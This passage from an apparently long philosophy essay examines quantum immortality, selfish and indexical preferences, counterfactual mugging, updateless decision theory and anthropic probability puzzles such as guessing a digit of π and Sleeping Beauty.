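Survivors' risk of injury grows because winning is so unlikely. At even odds, the same fault would give them about a one-in-a-million chance of injury. In the ideal case of vacuum decay, nobody is left injured. The example therefore gives survivor-only agents a strong reason to avoid most gambles they could actually face, but it doesn't show that their values are inconsistent.

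One reader of the post noticed that selecting for survival wouldn't magnify every kind of fault. The difference between real and merely possible branches explains why. A fault might have a hidden cause that is present in either all the branches or none of them, with a one-in-a-million probability of being present. An agent who averages over her real copies takes one average for each case and weights the two by their probabilities. In the likely case, where the cause is absent, all her survivors are winners, so her chance of injury stays close to one in a million.

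Now suppose she discards every branch in which she is dead, including branches that are merely possible. The faulty case contains two million times as many surviving branches as the other, which makes up for its improbability, so her chance of injury is again two in three. The two kinds of agent can disagree only when they don't know how the branches are distributed.

### Does everyday branching cost anything?

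Immortalists can ask in reply why measure matters. Turchin remarks that if the absence of a branch counted as a death, a person would be dying every second in millions of ways. Ordinary choices seem to raise the same difficulty. Suppose you can't decide between ten equally good jobs and let a quantum event choose. Ten different people will live out the results, each with a tenth of your present measure. You will never observe the decline, but you wouldn't observe it if a vacuum bubble destroyed nine tenths of your measure either. If the bubble would be a disaster, why doesn't choosing a job this way trouble you?

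Together, the ten successors have all of your measure. Mallah makes this point about a person who grows older in safety and splits into *N* observers with different experiences. The person's initial squared amplitude is divided among the *N* branches, and the total doesn't change. *Quantum Theory and Determinism* (2014) states the general rule that a world's measure can change only if the world splits into more worlds with the same total.

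That rule also covers lethal events, since the branches with the bubble keep their measure even though they no longer contain you. An agent who adds up her successors' welfare therefore values the ten jobs at 10 × (1/10) × $q$ = $q$, where $q$ is the value of a life in any of them, so she has lost nothing. If a bubble destroyed nine of the ten branches, she would be left with $q$/10.

After the split, each successor has a tenth of the original measure. Even if she regrets this, it doesn't change what she should do next, because the value of every policy still open to her is multiplied by the same one tenth. The same reasoning removes one motive for averaging. *For The People Who Are Still Alive* reports no wish to branch faster, but an agent who adds by measure has no such wish either, because faster branching wouldn't give her more measure.

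Turchin's challenge still has some force against an agent who counts only successors very similar to her present self. If half of the ten jobs would turn her into someone she no longer recognised, she would count half her measure as lost. That doesn't seem absurd, since many people worry about how a career will change them.

A related argument by Turchin is harder for her to answer. In a very large universe, two women named Alice might share every memory except the colour of their first cup. If both forget the colour, their minds become identical, and Turchin reasons that each Alice's measure has doubled. Forgetting a thousand such details would multiply it by about $10^{300}$, enough to offset a thousand 50% chances of death. Turchin finds it absurd that anyone should try to gain measure by losing memories, and takes this as a warning against multiplying utilities by measure.

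An agent with total preferences gains nothing when the two Alices forget, because their combined measure stays the same. But an agent who adds up the welfare of everyone whose mind exactly matches her own would count the forgetting as a gain, even though the only change is that more people now fit her definition of "me".

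## Would an agent with indexical preferences choose to keep them?

An agent with indexical preferences would often choose to replace them if she could. A preference is *indexical* if you can state it only with words such as "I", "here" or "now". Two people who both think "I want to be well off" want different things. Where people branch or have copies, one person can also want different things at different times, because "I" covers all her successors before a split and only one of them afterwards. If she foresees this change, she has a reason to prevent it, since her later self will work against what she wants now. An agent who would not choose to replace her own preferences or decision rule is *reflectively consistent*.

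### Three ways to build a selfish agent

People seem to care about themselves more than about others, yet no baby's brain contains a description of the person it belongs to. So what does a selfish preference consist of? In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai lists three possible designs (the labels are not Dai's):

- **Perception-based.** The agent's utility depends on what she perceives, such as her own pleasure and pain. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, works like this.
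- **Fixed-description.** The agent has an unchanging utility function over whole worlds, which contains a description detailed enough to pick her out.
- **Narrowing.** The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time she observes something, she stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed it too, until only she and any exact duplicates remain.

Armstrong's physically and psychologically selfish agents both have fixed descriptions. They can differ because "selfish" only partly defines a utility function.

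Dai thinks that humans can't start out with a fixed description of themselves. One commenter replied that a preference can point to its owner without describing her, just as an address in a computer's memory refers to whatever that computer stores there. This is a plausible account of human selfishness, but it makes copying a problem. If a machine duplicates a person, both copies inherit the same pointer, but it refers to a different person for each of them, the way the same address refers to different data on another computer.

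### Counterfactual mugging and the two copies

Dai judges perception-based and narrowing agents to be reflectively inconsistent because of how they respond to counterfactual mugging, a problem from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You first hear about the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

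Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the coin lands tails, paying only costs you $100. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article, notes that causal and evidential decision theorists would both refuse to pay Omega, although they would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked in advance.

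A perception-based agent refuses to pay because she updates. Dai illustrates this with a simplified AIXI that gives equal probability to a heads environment and a tails environment. Once it learns that the coin landed tails, it considers only the tails environment, where keeping the money is better. A narrowing agent refuses because she no longer cares about the version of herself who sees heads. An agent with a fixed description that covers her after either result will pay.

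With a quantum coin, the heads branch is real, and paying $100 gets an actual successor $10,000. Nesov rules this out by supposing that the coin lands tails in almost all of the measure. In that case, even someone who cares equally about everyone who exists, but not about people who might have existed, will keep the $100 once she knows the coin landed tails.

It isn't always better to be someone who pays, either. A commenter imagined an opposite being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you were equally likely to meet either being, a policy of refusing would be worth $5,000 on average and paying only $2,475. Paying is better only if the chance of meeting the opposite being is below about a third.

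Other commenters doubted that anyone could pose the problem to AIXI. AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable models of the world, so none of its models can include AIXI itself. Dai's other example avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need a predictor. A machine is about to copy you, and one of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, you want the chooser to give the other copy the 2 units, whether you add up the pleasure of both copies (2 against 1) or think you have an even chance of being either one (an expected 1 against ½).

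But a perception-based chooser will feel only her own pleasure, so she takes the 1 unit. A narrowing chooser does the same, because the other copy hasn't experienced receiving the offer. Before the copying, both kinds of agent would therefore want to make themselves more generous.

An agent with a fixed description has no such wish. If the description covers both copies, the chooser gives away the 2 units, as planned. If it covers only the original body, the original would take the 1 unit and the duplicate would give away the 2. These choices are consistent, but a duplicate who gives up her own pleasure for someone else isn't selfish in any ordinary sense.

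Describing the narrowing agent's change of preferences as learning, as one reader did to defend her, doesn't remove the conflict. If she has always cared about one particular person and is only finding out who it is, she has no reason to fix her preferences at today's best guess. But if she has an even chance of being either copy, she expects 1 unit from a generous chooser and half a unit from a greedy one, so she still wants to bind the chooser in advance.

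In a forum commenter's symmetrical version of the mugging, the expected loss becomes certain. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after the opposite result. An agent who pays after either result always ends up $9,900 richer, while one who stops caring about the other result keeps her $100 and gets nothing more.

### Freezing or rewinding

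An agent who wants her preferences to stop changing can *freeze* them, turning her current values into a fixed utility function, or *rewind* them to what they were before some earlier change. Dai expects a narrowing AI to freeze, because it would judge the options by its current values, and a fixed copy of those values serves them best. People also ask whether their values are the right ones. Someone may conclude that it was a mistake to let her observations change what she cares about, and try to undo the changes. If she rewinds to before her first observation, she is no longer selfish.

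In the copy case, a narrowing agent who freezes her preferences the day before will give away the 2 units. If she freezes them after learning that she is the chooser, she will take the 1 unit and permanently favour herself over her copy. Rewinding her preferences by a day makes her generous to her copy again, and rewinding them to birth makes her just as generous to a stranger.

Dai also mentions the possibility of keeping an "irrational" decision theory, because we may value a way of deciding that doesn't feel too alien. Dai reached no conclusion in 2011 and was still undecided in the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). There Dai explains why people might not be able to stop at freezing. Someone might resolve that, if they ever become convinced of updateless reasoning, they will apply it from the standpoint of what they believe today. If they are later convinced,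 they may reflect that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen had they known about the idea, that they failed to do so only by accident, and that they could correct this by acting as if they had.

Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to be able to lock in their preferences. This is a good objection to freezing preferences as well as to rewinding them, because our current selves may one day seem as ignorant as a ten-year-old.

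### When the survivor stops caring about the dead

A narrowing agent stops caring about the branches in which she died only when she wakes up after the gamble, which is too late to support the immortality argument. On the night of the gamble, she hasn't yet observed anything that separates the surviving branches from the fatal ones, so she still cares about both. In the earlier example, with a death constant of zero, she values playing at 6 and declining at 10, so she declines. To recommend the gamble in advance, the immortalist has to discard the fatal branches before any observation justifies it.

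The change can still do harm after she wakes. Suppose a vacuum bubble is due in half of tonight's measure. Omega can stop it, and will do so if it predicts that she would make a small sacrifice tomorrow in the branches where no bubble was due. Her life is worth 10, or 9 if she makes the sacrifice. She wakes up, and Omega truthfully tells her that no bubble was due in her branch and asks her to make the sacrifice.

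The night before, with a death constant of zero, a policy of agreeing is worth ½ × 9 + ½ × 10 = 9.5 and one of refusing is worth ½ × 10 = 5, so a narrowing agent wants to agree. The next morning she compares 9 with 10 and refuses. Omega predicted this, so it never stopped the bubble. She would have done better to freeze her preferences before going to bed.

A survivor-only agent is consistent here. Even the night before, she would rather let the bubble come than give up 1 unit to stop it. If she agrees to the sacrifice, her survivors' average welfare is 9.5, because half of them make it. If she refuses, only half the measure survives, but the average is 10.

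### Survivor-only preferences can reverse

In other cases, such as this invented one, a survivor-only agent does change her mind. A quantum coin lands tails in half the measure, where the agent has a life worth 1 and no further choices. If it lands heads, she chooses between option A, in which she certainly survives with a life worth 6, and option B, in which she survives in a tenth of the heads measure with a life worth 7. Death would be sudden, as usual.

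Before the toss, option A gives an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × 6 = 3.5. With option B, the surviving measure is 0.5 on tails and 0.05 on heads, so the average is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 7}{0.55} \approx 1.55.$$

She therefore plans to choose A. But once the coin has landed heads, all her surviving successors will have lives worth 6 if she chooses A and 7 if she chooses B, so she will then prefer B.

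| When she decides | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor-only, before the toss, tails worth 1 | 3.5 | 1.55 | A |
| Survivor-only, before the toss, tails worth 10 | 8 | 9.73 | B |
| Survivor-only, after heads | 6 | 7 | B |
| Fixed $C = 0$, before the toss, tails worth 1 | 3.5 | 0.85 | A |
| Fixed $C = 0$, after heads | 6 | 0.7 | A |

Option B removes most of the heads survivors, so the tails survivors get about 91 per cent of the weight in the average instead of half. This lowers the average if life on tails is bad and raises it if it is good. The agent changes her mind if a life on tails is worth less than about 5.8, and wants B from the start if it is worth more.

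An agent with a fixed death constant never reverses her preference. The tails branch adds the same amount to both options, so she compares them the same way before and after the toss. David Wallace makes this kind of consistency over time an axiom of rational choice in a branching world.

The survivor-only agent's preferences also violate the axiom of independence, a standard assumption of expected utility theory. The axiom says that what you prefer in one possible world shouldn't depend on what happens in the others, which is reasonable if only one of them will be real. Dai's *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) argues that the axiom can fail when the "possibilities" are different places in the same world. Suppose you and your duplicate wake up in identical rooms, there are two vaccines, and you want at least one of you to get one that works. You can each press a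 button for either vaccine, or a third button that gives one vaccine to the original and the other to the duplicate. The third button is best, but you can't say how good it is for you to get a particular vaccine without knowing which one your duplicate gets.

This seems a sensible preference, so letting the value of one branch depend on another isn't necessarily irrational. The person in the vaccine case doesn't reverse, because she has the same goal before and after waking. The survivor-only agent does, because the group she averages over changes. "My surviving successors" includes the people on tails before the toss, but not after the coin lands heads.

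She could avoid this by fixing before the toss which people count in her average. After heads she would still include the tails survivors, and would choose A if their lives were worth 1. But if their lives were worth 10, she would take a 90 per cent risk of death because people she can't affect are doing well.

If she instead rewinds to before many earlier branchings, her average will include a huge number of successors who never face this choice. Their average welfare then sets the value of death, as the welfare of unaffected near-copies does in a large universe. She will choose A as long as those other lives are worth less than about 5.9 on average. Rewinding makes her almost an ordinary self-regarding agent with a fixed death constant, though the constant may be high enough for her to accept the gamble.

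### Does UDT solve the problem or assume it away?

An updateless agent doesn't reverse her preferences, because her utility function assigns a value to each whole history of the world and her observations don't change it. In 2023, Dai argued that this avoids the problem only by assuming that she has no indexical preferences. UDT lets her value some of her copies more than others, but she must always value them in the same way, and humans don't seem to do that. Dai also thought it unsatisfactory to tell humans to use causal decision theory instead, because once they could rewrite themselves, they would have a reason to abandon both the theory and their indexical preferences.

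A commenter pointed out that non-indexical preferences aren't reflectively consistent either if the agent updates. Before the toss, an altruist would agree to pay Omega, but she may refuse once she has ruled out heads.

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the theory of learning agents, replied to Dai that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, and that failing to do so is irrational. Kosoy compares the problem to hyperbolic discounting, a common pattern of impatience in which someone may prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow. In both cases, versions of the same person disagree about what to value. Kosoy accepts that this may describe human psychology accurately, but thinks that the versions of a rational agent should be able to negotiate with each other and settle on one coherent set of preferences.

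This is good advice for an agent about to step into the copying machine, but it is less persuasive afterwards, when she can no longer gain from the deal. It also doesn't help much with lethal gambles. A branch in which the agent is dead contains no copy to negotiate, so only her earlier self can take that branch into account. And although Kosoy's commitment would stop an agent from favouring herself over her copies, she could still rank policies by the average welfare of the copies who remain, and so prefer a few happy copies to many slightly less happy ones.

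### "I never made that commitment"

A selfish chooser can also reply that she never made the commitment, even if she should have. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, defends this reply with the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. On this view, your earlier self is just another agent with whom you may need to coordinate. If she can bind you to an action, she should. But if she only intended you to be generous, you are no more obliged to comply than other people are to follow a social norm because she endorses it. When the chooser takes her 1 unit, the result is worse by her earlier self's standards, but it follows from the decisions of two agents, neither of whom made a mistake.

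DiGiovanni gave Dai a similar answer in 2024, when Dai found it strange that indexical preferences might be correct if nearly all agents would get rid of them once they could. DiGiovanni said those agents would have predecessors who had bound them. Someone with no such predecessor is in a different situation, so it isn't surprising if a different choice is best for her.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes that we make the missing commitment now, by resolving to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. This single resolution would cover situations nobody has thought of yet. The essay argues that people can do this, since deciding tonight to get up early can itself get you out of bed. DiGiovanni doubts that such resolutions would hold in strange cases. Once you have worked up the willpower to go to the gym, exercising feels easier than going home, but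 intending to turn down money doesn't make it easier to refuse when it is in front of you.

DiGiovanni's defence is most convincing for agents who had no earlier self. The people created by Armstrong's coupon machine, for example, did not exist before the point at which they could have committed to a price. Someone facing a lethal gamble usually could have committed beforehand. In the example with options A and B, the agent existed before the toss and could foresee that she would change her mind. If life on tails was worth 1, her expected value was 3.5 if she bound herself to A and 1.55 if she didn't. Even if choosing B is not irrational for her later self, her earlier self had a strong reason to prevent it.

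However, a commitment only makes her follow her earlier preferences, which may be reckless. If life on tails is worth 10, she wants B before the toss too, and if she has committed to sticking to her plans, she will go through with the gamble even if she becomes afraid.

### Caring about yourself and others in different ways

Dai has suggested a compromise in which the part of an agent's utility function that concerns other people is updateless and never drops a branch, while the part that concerns herself changes as she makes observations. To show why an agent might want to care less about other outcomes, Dai uses a version of counterfactual mugging in which the reward on heads is $101 instead of $10,000. A fully updateless agent still hands over $100 on tails, for an expected gain of 50 cents. An agent who cares somewhat less about her counterpart on heads can refuse.

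Suppose she gives this counterpart a fraction $w$ of the concern she has for herself. She then pays on tails only if the reward is more than \$100/$w$. If $w$ is one half, she won't pay for a reward below \$200, but she still accepts Nesov's original offer, and so would anyone whose $w$ is above 1 per cent.

In the earlier gamble, other people's welfare is 100 where the agent lives and 95 where she dies. Suppose the part of her utility function that concerns herself is survivor-only. Declining is worth 100 + 10 = 110, and playing is worth 97.5 + 12 = 109.5, so she declines. The 2.5 units that others lose on average outweigh the 2 she thinks she gains. Like the people in the discussions Mallah followed, she refuses for the sake of others. But she would play if the prize were 13, or if her death didn't reduce other people's welfare.

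The two-part agent is still not reflectively consistent. Before the toss, she cares equally about herself on heads and on tails, so she wants to accept any reward above $100. Afterwards, with $w$ at one half, she insists on $200. For rewards in between, she would like to commit in advance to accepting. But leaving her preferences alone never costs her more than $50 in expectation. The reference article on UDT warns that self-modification is inherently risky, so she may reasonably decide that saving $50 isn't worth the risk.

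## Does a survivor still face a question about probability?

A survivor still faces a question about probability, because she wakes up not knowing certain things, such as which branch she is in. The policy she chose the night before specifies what she should do about them, but not how confident she should be. Critics therefore complain that updateless theorists respond to a question about what a survivor should believe with instructions for what she should do. A puzzle about the digits of π is a good test of this complaint, because it combines ignorance about branches with ignorance about something that is the same in every branch.

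### Guessing a digit of π

Miller and Turchin, in *Quantum Immortality*, imagine a sleeper who guesses the tenth digit of π before bed, with a 10 per cent chance of being right. Seven quantum coins are tossed overnight, and she survives only if her guess was right or all seven came up heads, which happens in 1/128 of the measure. The threat to her life can again be a vacuum bubble. If she wakes up, how confident should she be that she guessed right?

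If the guess was right, all of her measure survives the night. If it was wrong, only 1/128 does. Ordinary updating on survival therefore gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{128}} = \frac{128}{137} \approx 0.934.$$

Now suppose that she is certain to survive, as the immortality argument claims. There is a 90 per cent chance that her guess is wrong, and in that case she will survive anyway, because seven heads will come up. So she should be about 90 per cent confident that she will wake up to seven heads and a wrong guess. The probability that she guessed right is still 10 per cent.

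An immortalist can't combine the two calculations. If she is certain tonight that she will survive, and thinks that survival would make her guess 93.4 per cent likely to be right, then she must already be 93.4 per cent confident of it, even though she has no new evidence about the digit of π. Someone who gives survival its original probability of about 10.7 per cent avoids this problem, because 0.934 × 0.107 is about 0.1, her original confidence in the guess.

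Miller and Turchin see three possible responses. The immortalist can stop estimating probabilities, accept that she really can predict the digit, or suppose that future survival affects what she should expect to find around her now. They call this last idea an "anthropic future shadow". It could apply to the coins, which land differently in different branches, but not to π. Turchin and Miller (2025) apply the puzzle to someone who believes in quantum immortality and also expects AI to destroy humanity. She can survive because her fears were mistaken, which corresponds to the right guess, or because humanity was extremely lucky, which corresponds to the seven heads. Which of these she expects could affect how she invests.

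One reader of the original essay suggested that believing in quantum immortality is like hearing from a truthful genie that you will live. In a single world, the genie's answer would be good evidence about π, because it is much likelier to be "yes" if you guessed right. But many-worlds guarantees a survivor whatever the digit is, so the immortalist's certainty tells her nothing about π. That makes 10 per cent the better answer for her, but it leads to trouble if she looks at the coins before she looks up the digit:

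| Probability on waking | Ordinary updating | Survival guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| The guess was right | 93.4% | 10% |
| All seven coins landed heads | 7.3% | 90.1% |
| The guess was right, after seeing seven heads | 10% | 0.09% |
| The guess was right, after seeing any tails | 100% | 100% |

Seven fair coin tosses carry no information about π. Yet if survival was guaranteed, a survivor who sees seven heads has to conclude that her guess about π was almost certainly wrong. A survivor who updates in the ordinary way returns to her initial 10 per cent probability that the guess was right.

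Miller and Turchin connect the 10 per cent answer with a view of identity in which your chance of being a particular successor depends on the path that leads to that successor. Suppose a machine copies you, and then copies the copy. On this view, you have a one-half chance of being the original and a one-quarter chance of being each of the other two, whereas counting the three resulting people equally gives a one-third chance of being each. Turchin worries that the path view adds a hidden variable, since nobody could discover these chances by examining the three people.

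A commenter replied that the people's history is physical, and that we reason this way about everything else. If a coin toss decides whether you draw from a bag with one red ball or a bag with 1,000 blue ones, your chance of drawing red is a half, however many blue balls there are. The reply removes some of the mystery, but the coin selects one of the bags, whereas nothing selects one of the three people.

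### The guess as a coupon

An updateless agent can turn the survivor's question into one about how much to pay for a coupon. She can buy the coupon on waking, before she looks at the coins, and it pays £1 if her guess was right. The evening before, she decides the most she will pay for it, £x.

If she adds up her survivors' welfare by measure, the policy of buying is worth

$$0.1(1-x) - 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{128}\,x,$$

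which is positive up to a price of about 93p. If she instead takes one average over her survivors in case the guess was right and another in case it was wrong, the policy is worth

$$0.1(1-x) - 0.9x,$$

and her limit is 10p. The death constant affects neither price, because buying the coupon doesn't change who survives.

Both agents give the digit a probability of 10 per cent and seven heads a measure of 1/128, but they disagree about whether a loss matters less when fewer survivors, by measure, bear it. So both answers to the puzzle have a use, and neither agent can predict π better than anyone else. The adder pays 93p for a coupon that she buys only where she survives. She would pay 10p, like anyone else, for a coupon that settled this evening, before the danger.

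The adder's prices also behave more like probabilities. She will pay 10p on seeing seven heads, whether she sets that price before or after looking. An averager who plans ahead will resolve to pay at most 0.09p on seeing seven heads, because all her survivors see seven heads if the guess was wrong, but only 1/128 of them do if it was right. Once she has looked, she may average only over the survivors who also saw seven heads, and then she will pay 10p. To keep to her plan, she has to fix in advance whom she averages over, as in the earlier cases.

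A survivor who is offered no coupon can still wonder whether she guessed the digit correctly, and whether a wrong guess should astonish her or be what she expected. The two prices correspond to different answers to the second question, and her preferences about money seem a strange reason for choosing between them.

### Predictions without bets

In the comments on Miller and Turchin's essay, Turchin argues that entering a lethal gamble is an action, whereas quantum immortality is "just a prediction of future observations" and so depends less on decision theory. Turchin adds that we should distrust any decision theory designed to block quantum immortality, because using it to argue against immortality would be circular.

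Vladimir Nesov answered that once we know which branches exist and who is in them, there are no further facts to discover about quantum immortality. We then need decision theory to settle how much the consequences in each branch count. Nesov compared the first-person perspective to the taste of cheese, which is real but doesn't help anyone design a computer chip. Turchin replied that people can agree that a copy of them will exist somewhere and still disagree about whether they will be that copy. The first-person perspective also lets him make predictions by treating himself as a random sample from a group of minds.

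The charge of circularity doesn't apply to UDT. An updateless hitchhiker pays her driver for reasons unrelated to immortality. UDT also doesn't forbid lethal gambles, since an agent that cares only about the outcomes it survives can follow UDT and still take them.

Even a survivor who cares only about accuracy has to decide whose accuracy counts, and how much. Suppose she writes down a number *p* for her confidence that the guess was right, and her penalty is the squared distance between *p* and the truth, which is 1 or 0. She should write 0.934 to minimize the total penalty over all her survivors, but 0.10 to keep the average penalty low in each of the two cases.

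Repeating the experiment won't settle this for her. A reader of the essay thought it would, because onlookers who check the digit whenever somebody survives will find that about 93 per cent of the guesses were right. In 1,000 trials with different digits, though, suppose 100 guesses are right and 900 are wrong. Every trial has a branch with a survivor, so counting by trial gives 100 survivors who guessed right and 900 who guessed wrong. Counting by measure gives 100 and about 7. Onlookers get 93 per cent because they rarely see the survivors in small branches, which gives them a good reason to count by measure. An immortalist doesn't accept that this reason applies to her.

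Turchin could still argue that expecting something is different from trying to minimise a penalty. That may be true, but he would then have to explain what makes one expectation correct and another mistaken when both are consistent with everything anyone in any branch will observe.

### Betting rates and degrees of belief

Another objection, from a forum discussion, is that the rate at which someone will trade her own goods for another person's depends on her values, so it is not a probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. One person lives on Monday either way. On heads the world then ends, and on tails a different person lives on Tuesday. The Monday person knows what day it is and thinks there is an even chance that the Tuesday person will exist. If she cares about him as much as herself, she will give up one cube of chocolate to guarantee him two if he exists. If she is selfish, she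 won't give up a cube however many he would get. It would be absurd to say that her probability for his existence falls from a half to zero when she becomes selfish.

An updateless agent can accept all of this. Her 93p and 10p are prices, and the probabilities she uses to calculate them stay the same whatever she cares about. The objection works only against people who also say that asking about probabilities makes no sense apart from decisions. UDT doesn't require that view. Armstrong makes the more modest claim that following ADT brings practical gains, and doesn't call it the ideal decision theory.

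Philosophers have found the same gap between betting odds and credences in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Christopher Hitchcock argued that Beauty's credence (degree of belief) in heads should be 1/3 because that matches her fair betting odds. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, deny that credences must follow fair odds in such a case. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, accepts the gap but draws a lesson closer to the updateless one. Agents who may live through several situations they can't tell apart avoid certain losses if they act on their betting odds rather than their credences, which suggests that the odds guide rational action.

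The commenter with the chocolate example favoured a way of setting credences that doesn't depend on bets or other decisions, which is to update only on the fact that *somebody* with exactly your memories exists. In the π case, the survivor's confidence on waking is then 10 per cent, because such a person exists whatever the digit is. If she then sees any tails, her confidence rises to 100 per cent. If she sees seven heads, it stays at 10 per cent, because somebody who sees seven heads also exists whatever the digit is. Her confidence can therefore rise but never fall, and if she knows that in advance, it should have been higher to begin with.

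Another participant, who had once favoured the same rule, described a related problem in which identical people are each about to toss a coin twenty times. Beforehand, the rule gives them no reason to believe that the universe is large. Afterwards, each has a distinctive record of heads and tails. Somebody is more likely to have that record in a large universe, so they all become more confident that theirs is large, whatever they saw. The participant had a variation of the rule that avoids this problem, but gave up the rule after noticing that a continuous series of variations on Sleeping Beauty connects a case where the answer is clearly 1/3 to one where it is clearly 1/2. This doesn't prove that no good rule exists, but the question that decision theory supposedly avoids is hard even for people who tackle it directly.

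### Counting survival twice

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends the most direct answer, that a survivor should update on what she observes and then act on the updated probabilities. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected consequences, given that you perform it. The usual objection is that an EDT agent who updates with the self-indication assumption (SIA) will accept bets that are certain to lose her money.

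In a version with Sleeping Beauty, Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that wins £17 on heads and loses £14 on tails, which is worth £1.50 on average. At each awakening she can take another that loses £19 on heads and wins £6 on tails. With SIA she gives tails a probability of 2/3. She also knows that on tails she will make the same choice at both awakenings and win £12 altogether. The second bet looks worth ⅔ × 12 − ⅓ × 19, or about £1.67, so she takes it. But on heads she has now won £17 and lost £19, and on tails she has lost £14 and won £12, so she is £2 poorer either way.

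According to the objectors, her mistake is to count the extra awakening twice, once when she raises the probability of tails and again when she doubles the winnings. The π survivor can make the same mistake. If she updates to 93.4 per cent and then weights her gains and losses by the measure of survivors who share them, she will pay more than 99.9p for the coupon, whereas the adder, who counts the measure once, will pay 93p.

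DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, EDT tells her to commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she has good reason when she wakes up to think that tails is likely, and the second bet is worth taking whatever she did on Sunday. DiGiovanni's more important reply is that the double counting arises only for agents who treat their copies' choices as linked and care about their copies' winnings, so a selfish person or a causal decision theorist could update in the same way without double counting. Giving up a belief to avoid the loss would mean adjusting your view of the world to suit your values and your theory of choice, which DiGiovanni finds "bizarrely ad hoc".

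Refusing to update doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, ten people enter a room and a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, they all get one. Suppose everyone in a red jacket can accept a deal that pays £5 on heads and costs £1 on tails. Before the toss, each person expects to lose 25p by accepting (½ × ⅒ × 5 − ½ × 1). But someone who finds herself in a red jacket, still gives heads a probability of a half, and thinks only of her own money will expect to gain £2 (½ × 5 − ½ × 1).

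This is a strong argument against choosing your beliefs by their effect on your bets, but a weak one against UDT, which doesn't require you to do that. An updateless person in the red jacket refuses the deal because of the 25p loss, whatever she believes about the coin once she has the jacket on. DiGiovanni acknowledges that if you choose by the updateless version of EDT, the rule you use to form beliefs doesn't affect your choices. The two sides could agree that the π survivor should be 93.4 per cent confident and still disagree about how someone who never chose a policy should act on that confidence. The π survivor did have a chance to choose one, since she knew the rules when she went to bed.

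### Is survival evidence for many-worlds?

Whether a survivor should become more confident of many-worlds depends on the same choice between two ways of describing the evidence. Tegmark's survivor of ten 50% chances of death multiplied the odds in favour of many-worlds by 1,024. Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, defends the many-worlds account of probability. But according to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, he denies that survival confirms the theory, since the survivor learns that *she* survived and not just that somebody did.

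| What the survivor updates on | Probability that the π guess was right | Odds of many-worlds after ten even dangers |
|---|---|---|
| "I survived", as likely as the measure that survives | 93.4% | Unchanged |
| "Somebody with my memories survived", certain on many-worlds | 10% | Multiplied by 1,024 |

An immortalist can't use both the 93.4 per cent from one row and the factor of 1,024 from the other. If she can infer from her survival that she probably guessed right, she can't also infer from it that many-worlds is true.

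Adders and averagers also value coupons differently. Suppose the survivor of the ten dangers initially gave many-worlds a probability of one half, and can buy a coupon that pays £1 if many-worlds is true. An adder will pay up to 50p, as Papineau would advise, because the measure of survivors on many-worlds equals the chance of a survivor in a single world. Someone who averages over all her real successors will pay up to 99.9p, as Tegmark's survivor would, because all her successors gain if many-worlds is true, while in a single world she has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving to lose her money.

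The factor of 1,024 also shrinks if many people faced the same dangers, because it would then be unsurprising for someone to survive even in a single world. Turchin argues that this explanation fails after thirty dangers, each with an even chance of death, because there would probably be no survivor even if everyone on Earth had faced them. But eight billion people would leave seven or eight survivors on average, and it would take about forty such dangers to bring the chance of any survivor below 1 per cent.

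Fine-tuning is the apparent fact that the constants of physics had to lie in a narrow range for life to exist. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that anyone who rejects the evidence of survival for Papineau's reason should also accept Roger White's objection to multiverse explanations of fine-tuning. Yet Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have all indicated that they find such explanations viable.

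Papineau could reply that the survivor existed before the danger, so she can treat her own existence as background knowledge and ask how likely she was to live, whereas nobody existed beforehand to ask whether our universe would permit life. The paper answers that this helps only if there is a fact about which survivor is *her*. On Parfit's view, and on the similar view of the philosopher Theodore Sider, no such fact exists beyond psychological continuity. After an ordinary measurement, "I am the one who saw up" is still new information because she could have found herself seeing down, but when the other outcome kills her instantly, there is nobody else she could have found herself to be.

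Papineau can get what he needs from David Lewis's account of identity, on which two people were present all along, exactly alike until the measurement, and the survivor discovers which of them she was. But this requires a *haecceity*, a bare "thisness" that distinguishes one person from another who is the same in every detail. Carroll explicitly rejects anything of the kind, and Wallace doubts that there is a fact about which account of identity is right.

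The argument shows that Papineau's stated reason commits him to more than he may want. Others can share his conclusion without that commitment, because SIA treats the two cases differently. If we count observers by measure, many-worlds contains no more survivors than we would expect in a single world, so survival doesn't change the odds of many-worlds. A multiverse of *additional* universes contains more observers, so SIA raises its probability. Someone who uses SIA can therefore accept that kind of multiverse and still deny that survival confirms many-worlds.

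SIA has problems of its own. It would favour the larger multiverse even if the constants of physics needed no explanation, so fine-tuning adds little to the case for it. A critic may also suspect that treating "I exist" as evidence brings back a special fact about who "I" am. The adder who pays 50p for the many-worlds coupon doesn't need that fact, since her price follows from counting every survivor, weighted by measure. But her price alone doesn't determine what she should believe.

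## Is any of these preferences rationally required?

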